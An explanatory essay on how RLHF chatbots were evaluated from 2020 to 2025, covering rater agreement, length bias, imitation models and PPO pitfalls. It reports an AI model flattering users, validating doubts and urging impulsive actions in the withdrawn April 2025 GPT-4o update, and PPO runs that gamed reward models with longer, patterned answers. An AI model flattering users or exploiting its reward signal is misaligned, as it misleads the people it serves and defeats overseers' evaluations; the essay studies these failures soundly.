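Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time. On tasks such as summarization, where the prompt contains all the information that the answer should use, InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3, in 21% of answers against 41%. A rater can check such an answer without a search engine, which avoids some of the trouble that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had with factual errors.

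Open groups wanted to reproduce results like the 73%, but Ouyang and colleagues did not adjust their main results for length, even though several of them had worked on the 2020 paper. Trained raters and detailed instructions did not prevent wordiness either. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that nobody could predict the result accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's density, and only then mentioned that the cannonball might obliterate the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions caused some of this, because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.

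OpenAI hired a second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, to test whether InstructGPT merely suited the tastes of its original 40 raters. The new raters came from the same companies but had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, and they agreed with each other 77% of the time, against 73% in the first group. This kind of test can detect overfitting to particular raters but not a preference that most people share, and most people seem to prefer longer answers.

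### Weekly conversations at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues gave their raters a more active role. Anthropic's crowdworkers talked with a model and asked for help with any task that could be done in text. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the worker chose the more helpful and honest one. Other workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the worse of the two. *Constitutional AI* (2022) later used the same helpfulness process and describes the two collections as separate datasets.

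The workers wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they were asking for. OpenAI's contractors often had to infer what a customer wanted, which Ouyang and colleagues list as a weakness of their evaluation. But a worker paid to think of a task may care less about the answer than a real customer would.

Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, whereas OpenAI trained raters to apply the researchers' standards. This may be one reason Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only 63% of the time, but the two labs' tasks were also quite different. OpenAI's approach gives more consistent judgments by a particular standard of quality, while Anthropic's may come closer to how untrained users would react.

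The researchers updated the reward model and the language model roughly once a week, then gave the new model to the workers. Later comparisons involved better answers, which helped the reward model distinguish good answers from very good ones. The researchers converted workers' choices into Elo scores to compare versions, and the models trained on the updated data scored considerably higher than those trained on a fixed dataset.

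Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to play the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the model to the writers about 57% of the time. They warned against reading much into this result, since it may not represent performance on real tasks and nobody was trying to make the model fail. The figure also does not show whether answer length affected these preferences.

### Side-by-side tests at Meta

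For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators saw a prompt and two answers side by side, one from a Llama 2-Chat model and the other from an open or closed competitor. Some prompts were conversations of several turns. A conversation that began with ChatGPT's answers may be easier for ChatGPT to continue, so annotators built the conversations in four ways: with ChatGPT, with Llama 2-Chat, by alternating between the two, and by picking the better of their two answers at every turn.

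Meta also gave ChatGPT, PaLM and Falcon the same system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) as Llama 2-Chat. The AlpacaEval tests with different prompts showed that such details matter. To be fair to the open models, Meta limited both the conversation and the answer to 1,000 tokens and dropped longer prompts. Llama 2-Chat could handle 4,000 tokens, and Meta acknowledged that the limit may have hurt its own models' results.

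*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that the teams building the models had no access to the human evaluation prompts, so they could not tune a model to them, even by accident, as anyone could with AlpacaEval's 805 public instructions.

### What a university group could have had

Academic groups could get prompts from real users. By spring 2023 LMSYS had the conversations it had used to train Vicuna, and Stanford had the instructions from its Alpaca demo. These prompts matter because they differ from public language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT to models fine-tuned on two large collections of such tasks 78% and 79% of the time. Those collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

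A group that trained on Anthropic's public comparisons and then hired its own raters for the evaluation paid nothing extra to get raters who had no part in the training data.

Academic groups could also afford to ask separate questions about truth and harm, as the later HELM Instruct project showed, but it was harder to give raters enough time to answer them. If raters spent three to five minutes on each pair, as the Berkeley students did when they rechecked Chatbot Arena votes, AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions would take 40 to 67 hours. At the $21 an hour that AlpacaFarm's workers earned, each comparison of two models would cost between $850 and $1,400, compared with the $242 that AlpacaFarm paid for quick judgments. A university could pay that for the main result of a paper, but not for every experiment.

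When raters only evaluate finished models, training them and staying in contact with them takes more of the researchers' time than money. Producing training data to the same standard costs much more. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of hours of labeling, and even 2,000 hours at $21 an hour would come to $42,000, about 70 times the cost of building Alpaca.

Repeatedly collecting human ratings on new model versions was the hardest part for academic groups to copy. It requires a standing team of raters, a website that serves the latest model, and researchers who can retrain on the new data every week or so. Interconnects' *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's*, a practitioner's commentary from around the start of 2024, lists this iterative collection among the techniques that open groups had yet to learn. It estimates that doing RLHF well took a team of about five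 or more with strong engineering skills, and says the largest labs had contracts with Scale worth six to eight figures.

Collecting new comparisons in each round could plausibly keep answers shorter. If PPO makes a model wordy, raters in the next round compare two wordy answers and can reward the more concise one. A fixed dataset made from SFT answers contains few such pairs. By the end of OpenAI's summarization project, more than 8,000 of its comparisons were between two summaries from the same PPO model. But none of the labs' papers discussed here tests whether this kept answers shorter, and the summaries in OpenAI's project still got longer.

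Frontier labs could run live tests with users, which almost no one outside the companies could do. LMSYS was the exception because it ran Chatbot Arena, but a company could also see whether people kept using its product.

### How far the labs' raters could be trusted

Agreement between 63% and 77% is modest, since raters who guessed would agree 50% of the time. If raters made mistakes independently, 73% agreement would mean that each rater picks the better answer about 84% of the time, and 63% agreement would mean about 75%. Averaging thousands of such judgments still gives a precise result, but it doesn't remove the raters' shared preference for long answers.

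To limit costs, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons, so the data could not show which prompts people disagree about. Its InstructGPT contractors were mainly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and three quarters of those who answered a survey were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues said that such a group does not represent everyone who would use the model.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

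Two years after the first open reproductions, a much larger evaluation at OpenAI failed in a similar way. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

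The update had gone through four kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of maths, coding, chat and personality questions.
- Hands-on sessions with in-house experts, which staff called "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- An A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model and OpenAI compared their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

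The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged flattery in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no deployment test for it. OpenAI trusted the favorable results over the experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

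OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used them in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well. Academic groups had the same problem when they trained on preferences that favored length and then evaluated with a judge that also favored it. More users would have made the A/B result more precise but no less misleading.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before launches, to add an optional early testing phase, and to block a launch over behavior problems even when A/B test results looked good. It did not publish the data behind its explanation.

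### What the labs keep private, and their own automatic judges

The labs' papers from 2020 to 2023 describe their evaluations in detail, but the labs released too little data for anyone to repeat them. Meta published a long account of Llama 2's RLHF but, according to Interconnects, released neither the code nor the preference data. In its 2025 account, OpenAI says it combines many reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. It does not list the signals or their weights, identify the main one, or say how many people took part in the A/B test.

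The labs used automatic scoring themselves well before GPT-4. Ouyang and colleagues chose between versions of their SFT models by reward model score because it predicted human preferences better than the usual training metric did. Bai and colleagues checked for overfitting by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and using one to train the language model and the other to score it. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Academic groups could have copied this inexpensive test, though it would miss a length bias present in both halves of the data.

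In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic used a language model's judgments to train a model to be harmless, but still used human preferences to train it to be helpful. In 2024, Meta still relied on people for its main comparisons with competitors. Its annotators rated Llama 3 405B about level with a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on nearly all capabilities, consistent with the results of standard benchmarks.

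OpenAI's 2025 account mentions automated evaluations and says that expert testers are there to catch what those evaluations miss, but it does not say whether a language model grades any of the answers.

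## Could anyone tell in 2023 whether an open reproduction had worked?

A careful group could often tell, but not from a GPT-4 win rate alone. Three studies from May and June 2023 found favorable ratings that a second measurement did not support. The studies also found evidence that fine-tuning and RLHF had improved open models, so the ratings were not entirely wrong.

A group could misjudge its finished model in two ways. It could announce a success when training had changed little besides the style of the answers. Showing this requires a good score on the group's own test and a flat or falling score on a test with different weaknesses, such as a benchmark with an answer key. The group could also dismiss a model that had improved, and showing that requires a poor score on its own test and a clear gain on an independent one. Examples of dismissed models are harder to find because researchers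 seldom publish runs they think failed.

The answer also depends on what a group claimed. A group that said it had matched ChatGPT needed comparisons across many kinds of task, and even then it was comparing model weights with a product. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, points out that ChatGPT uses a separate model to decide whether an output is suitable, so an open model that handles offensive requests badly may just lack that filter. A group that said RLHF had improved its model only had to beat the SFT model it started from.

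### Imitation models that raters put close to ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a weaker model could improve by imitating ChatGPT, as Vicuna had done. The study trained GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT. It used only supervised fine-tuning, so its results don't cover RLHF.

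Seventy-one Mechanical Turk workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

Training open models to imitate ChatGPT brought little or no gain on tests with answer keys. Gudibande and colleagues measured academic knowledge with MMLU, coding with HumanEval, and factual recall with Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. After imitation training, LLaMA 13B's score on Natural Questions fell from 20% to 15%, and the 7B model's fell from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%.

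The models could learn to answer such questions when the training data contained them. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, and training on those raised the 13B model to 27% and the 7B model to 22%. General conversations had taught the models something else. The share of ChatGPT's list answers that the 13B-scale imitation also wrote as lists is one of several measures of style in the study:

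| Measure of style | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, which gives a rough ceiling, and by these measures the imitation model nearly reached it. In one example, a user asks how actor-critic improves on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Both models open with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary, but the researchers judged ChatGPT's answer mostly correct and the imitation model's completely inaccurate.

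Answer length probably explains little here, because the imitation models had learned to write about as much as ChatGPT on a given question. With length and layout nearly equal, accuracy was one of the main differences left, and crowdworkers with little time and no expert knowledge could easily miss it. The test also left out coding prompts, on which open models were especially weak, because the workers could not review them reliably.

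Imitation still helped the base models, which had often failed to follow instructions, stay on task and produce less toxic text. Users would notice this improvement, but Natural Questions scores alone would not show it. Gudibande and colleagues also acknowledge that ChatGPT may have seen some of the benchmark questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead.

### A 13B model above a 65B model

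In June, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared 12 public datasets for supervised fine-tuning in *How Far Can Camels Go?* They left reinforcement learning for later because open resources for it were still rare. Their main models, called Tülu, were LLaMA models trained on a mixture of seven of the datasets, including a collection of ShareGPT conversations that they also used on its own.

The table compares a 13B model trained only on ShareGPT with the 65B Tülu model and ChatGPT. The first column gives the AlpacaEval win rate against text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the judge. The other columns give percentage scores on benchmarks with answer keys: MMLU, grade-school maths, hard reasoning tasks, question answering in 11 languages, and Python programming.

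| Model | GPT-4 win rate | MMLU | Maths | Reasoning | Multilingual | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT 13B | 70.5 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| Tülu 65B | 61.8 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 54.4 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| ChatGPT | 83.6 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 66.1 | 51.9 | 88.4 |

The small model had the higher win rate but scored lower on every benchmark. It solved fewer than half as many maths problems as Tülu 65B. The paper states that Tülu 65B lagged behind ChatGPT in every setting, but its figures show an exception on multilingual questions. Fine-tuning does not explain this exception, because LLaMA 65B had scored 56.8 before any instruction training.

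Wang and colleagues found that, across 13B models trained on different datasets, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in the answers. Repeating a sentence makes an answer longer but adds no unique tokens, so the result fits the evidence that GPT-4 rejected repetitive padding while favoring answers that seemed to contain more.

Two of the datasets show how poorly the win rate could reflect ability. Answers averaged 358 tokens in ShareGPT and 31 in Flan V2, a collection of traditional language tasks. The 13B model trained on Flan V2 scored 50.6 on MMLU, slightly above the ShareGPT model's 49.3, but its win rate was only 3.2%, compared with 70.5% for the ShareGPT model.

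Some of that gap is fair, since a person who asks for travel advice and gets four words has reason to be annoyed. The correlation is also so high partly because the comparison includes several models that answer almost everything tersely. Wang and colleagues did not believe that GPT-4's judgments depended only on the number of unique tokens. Alpaca's 52,002 instructions allow a closer comparison, because they had one set of answers from text-davinci-003 and another from GPT-4, whose answers were about two and a half times as long. Training the 13B model on GPT-4's answers instead of text-davinci-003's raised its win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%, but its MMLU score only from 45.0 to 46.9 and its maths score from 9.5 to 16.5. Its multilingual score fell from 31.1 to 23.5.

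Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of length. GPT-4's answers were probably better as well as longer, and a model that copies GPT-4 may also score higher with a GPT-4 judge for other reasons.

Wang and colleagues were more optimistic about imitation than Gudibande and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues' results explain part of the disagreement. Training on ShareGPT raised the 13B model's MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3 when the prompt contained only the question. With five worked examples in the prompt, as Gudibande and colleagues ran the test, the score rose only from 46.4 to 47.7. The base model apparently already had most of the knowledge and needed help to answer in the right form. The maths score rose from 14.5 to 27.0 even with eight worked examples in the prompt, so ShareGPT training seems to have taught the model more than style.

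Eighteen researchers and students also rated the models' answers to 332 instructions, marking whether each answer was acceptable and which of two they preferred. These ratings largely agreed with the GPT-4 win rates and the benchmarks, and all of them put Tülu 65B ahead of Tülu 7B and behind ChatGPT.

This is good evidence that educated raters and GPT-4 could both recognize large differences. But people rated only four models, and the ShareGPT model that had beaten Tülu 65B was not one of them. In the one disagreement among the four, GPT-4 gave Tülu 7B a higher win rate than a 65B model trained only on human-written data (48.6% to 43.4%), while the human raters marked more of the 65B model's answers as acceptable.

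### A gain that human raters did not find

The third study did involve RLHF. AlpacaFarm's validation had shown that its simulator ranked training methods much as people did when each method was retrained on human preferences before people judged it. Dubois and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which people judged models trained on simulated preferences. The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003.

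| Model | Simulated judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | 36.7% | 44% |
| PPO on simulated preferences | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO on preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt | not reported | 50% |
| Best of 16 answers, reward model trained on human preferences | not reported | 51% |
| PPO on human preferences | not reported | 55% |

PPO's win rate rose ten points with the simulated judge but fell one point with human raters. The standard error of each human win rate is about 1.7 points, so the drop may be due to chance, but a true gain of more than about four points is unlikely.

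The 46.8% and the 43% probably belong to the same model, although the paper does not say so. The human raters saw the best PPO model from the simulator, taken after 40 training steps. The list of simulated win rates presumably includes the same model, but it does not give a step for PPO. One small reason for doubt is that the main text reports an average answer length for PPO that matches a model stopped after 20 steps. Even if the models differ, people rated the simulator's best PPO model, and it did not beat its starting point.

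The simulated judge was likely to favor this model because the same 13 simulated annotators had supplied the training preferences, with random errors added, and then judged the result. PPO could raise its score by learning preferences that those annotators shared with each other but not with people. The random errors probably also lowered the model's human ratings, since the model trained on a single consistent GPT-4 prompt did better with human raters. Dubois and colleagues described a tradeoff between a faithful simulator and a good model, and recommended using the standard simulator to compare methods, followed by training on human data. A group that skipped the human data to save money could have reported a ten-point improvement that its users would not have seen.

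The PPO model trained on human preferences scored 11 points above the SFT model, which is the strongest evidence in these studies that an academic group had made RLHF work. Answer length can't easily explain the whole gain. After 40 steps, this model's answers averaged 683 characters, compared with 278 for the SFT model. Models trained on simulated preferences wrote answers of roughly similar length, averaging 638 characters after 20 steps and 863 after 80, but human raters liked the 40-step version no better than the SFT model.

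The two runs used different training settings, which weakens the comparison. The KL coefficient was 0.02 with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones. The lower value may have let the simulated run drift further from the SFT model, though the reward scales may differ too. Preferences also don't measure factual accuracy. When Sun and colleagues counted facts in biographies, AlpacaFarm's PPO model had added more false statements than true ones.

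### Improvements that the tests could hide

A judge that rewards style can also give too little credit for ability. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA models of different sizes on the same ShareGPT data. Going from 13B to 65B raised the maths score from 27.0 to 59.0 and the coding score from 34.1 to 56.2, but the AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 70.5% to 73.6%. A group relying on the win rate would probably have decided that the larger model wasn't worth its cost.

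An 805-prompt test also could not reliably detect small gains. At the usual 95% confidence level, a gap between two models would need to be about five points to count, and the test would detect a true improvement of three points less than a quarter of the time. The odds of detection are somewhat better in practice because both models answer the same prompts, but many gains published in 2023 were this small.

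MT-Bench was noisier still. According to Lambert, its scores can vary by up to about half a point out of ten between runs, because the models' answers are partly random and the judge model behind OpenAI's API can change. He lists 7.34 for Zephyr β, 7.89 for the 70B version of Tulu 2, and 8.09 for Starling, a 7B model from Berkeley. ChatGPT scored 7.94. The gaps between ChatGPT, Tulu 2 and Starling are all smaller than the possible variation, so no one could tell from these scores whether either open model had caught up with ChatGPT, or whether Starling was better than Tulu 2, which is ten times its size.

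Benchmarks with answer keys had the opposite weakness and could miss real improvements. Lambert notes that RLHF had not been shown to raise scores much on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on standard tasks, though this was starting to change in 2024. RLHF mainly changes how a model uses what it knows, so a group that relied on that leaderboard could have trained a more helpful chatbot and concluded that RLHF had made no difference.

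### How much of the problem was evaluation?

For the goal of matching ChatGPT, the base model and the data were bigger obstacles than evaluation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data:

| Base model | Tokens in pretraining | MMLU after fine-tuning | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 32.6 | 25.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 34.8 | 23.5% |
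| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 48.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 57.3% |

The choice of base model changed the win rate by more than 30 points, whereas PPO had added about ten in AlpacaFarm, on a similar but not identical test. A university group could choose the best base model available, but it could not pretrain a better one. Gudibande and colleagues likewise argued that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. Better evaluation would have corrected the claims about these models, but it would not have improved the models.

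Preference data was also scarce. Lambert wrote in 2024 that the shortage severely limited experiments, and named Anthropic's comparisons, UltraFeedback and Nectar as the three main datasets. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, according to Interconnects. Zephyr and Tulu 2 were both trained on versions of it, and GPT-4 then graded both models on MT-Bench. The same arrangement had misled the simulated judge in AlpacaFarm, though AlpacaFarm used 13 annotators instead of a single model.

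DPO could add to the problem, since Singhal and colleagues had found that it lengthened answers on all three of their datasets. When later rankings controlled for length, the biggest falls were among open models trained on preferences. The MT-Bench scores of Zephyr and Tulu 2 were therefore not independent evidence of success, though this doesn't show that either model had failed.

Chatbot Arena collected votes from people who had no part in training the models, and Lambert considered it the most reliable of the common tests. But the votes arrived slowly, and the site accepted only the best models, so a group could not use it to choose between versions during development.

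Unpublished implementation details mattered most when a group tried to run PPO. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), from Fudan University and ByteDance, describes a standard PPO run on a 7B model that seemed to be working. The training loss settled and the reward kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 found a matching improvement in the answers. The model had fallen into a narrow set of patterns that the reward model scored highly, and its answers had become more predictable and uniformly longer.

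The researchers therefore recommend watching answer length, predictability and the KL divergence from the SFT model during training. These measurements take little extra computation and don't require a judge. They can warn of failure but can't show that training succeeded. The Fudan group found it hard to tell which of two models with similar abilities was better, and used the measurements to spot serious failures.

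Finding a stable version of PPO took many trials. One common trick, dividing each reward by a running standard deviation, made no real difference. Normalizing the rewards and then clipping extreme values helped for a while, but with some settings the drift returned in longer training. Only a penalty on the KL divergence or on changes in the randomness of the output kept training stable for long. Still, answers grew longer early in training with every method, and the researchers suspected that the reward model was biased.

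Their reward model's mistakes support that suspicion. One example is a pair of answers to a question in Chinese about who Zou Kai is. The better answer correctly says the Olympic gymnast was born in 1988. The longer one says he was born in 1981 in a different province and competed at the Sydney Olympics, when he was actually 12. The reward model scored the false answer much higher.

Accuracy on held-out preferences, the usual check of a reward model, would not have revealed every problem either. After 200 training steps, the reward model was about as accurate as it was after a full pass through the data, but using the 200-step version for PPO gave poor results. A team that tested only accuracy could have blamed PPO for a fault in the reward model.

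Dubois and colleagues had run into similar difficulties. PPO also trains a value model, which predicts how much reward a partly written answer will receive once finished. They got much better results when the value model started as a copy of the reward model rather than the SFT model. OpenAI had described that choice in its InstructGPT paper but had not released code. Dubois and colleagues' PPO models peaked after 40 to 80 of 390 training steps, so a group that let training finish would have ended with a worse model than it had earlier.

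Evaluation and implementation are hard to separate because researchers need a score to decide when to stop and which settings to keep. If the score favors longer answers, they will tend to pick settings that produce longer answers.

DPO avoided most of PPO's complexity, but it depended on settings that took time to find. Lambert credits Zephyr with discovering that unusually low learning rates, around 0.0000005, work well. Dubois and colleagues had used a rate 20 times as high, and DPO still matched PPO according to their simulated judge, so the low rate was not always necessary. We can't tell from the simulated result how people would have rated the model.

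A large lab could have removed some of this uncertainty by releasing its materials. Interconnects argues that one large sweep of DPO settings on Llama 2's preference data would have narrowed the error bars substantially and helped to settle whether RLHF needs reinforcement learning. It adds that most people with five years of RLHF experience worked at the large labs or were starting companies. The newsletter objects less than most critics to informal, impression-based testing, which the top labs also use, and mainly asks open groups to allow for their blind spots.

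The clearest success was on an older, narrower task, summarizing Reddit posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports a close reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 work on this task using the open Pythia models, including how PPO's results changed with model size. It attributes the success to specific design and implementation choices, which it documents in detail.

This project had advantages that nobody trying to copy ChatGPT had. OpenAI had published its summarization comparisons, described the method, and reported results at several model sizes, so the researchers had specific results to reproduce. The outputs were also short, which limited how far length could distort the results. Even so, an open version this detailed appeared only in March 2024, which suggests that implementation was a serious obstacle even when evaluation was not. The reproduction does not show that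 the same recipe would have produced a good general chatbot.

### Would the checks of 2026 have caught these errors?

By 2026 some researchers were measuring more than win rate. *Reward Bias Substitution*, for example, tracked answer length and accuracy on multiple-choice and free-form trivia questions.

Those measurements would have revealed the problem with the imitation models. A free-form trivia test is much like Natural Questions, on which the 13B model's score fell from 20% to 15%. Multiple-choice questions alone might not have shown the problem, since Wang and colleagues saw MMLU scores rise after training on the same kind of data. Reporting length beside the win rate would have raised doubts about the 13B ShareGPT model, and a maths test would have confirmed them.

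AlpacaFarm's ten-point gain would have been harder to detect. Accuracy tests can show that a model has become less truthful, but not whether people like its answers more. To measure that, a group needs a judge that did not supply the training preferences. At AlpacaFarm's prices, human ratings of the SFT and PPO models on all 805 prompts cost $484.

Wider measurement was not yet routine, judging by the survey of reward-bias corrections in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Groups elsewhere in open post-training may check their models more thoroughly. But an open group that trained on one model's preferences and reported only that model's judgments could still make the mistake that AlpacaFarm's human raters exposed in 2023.
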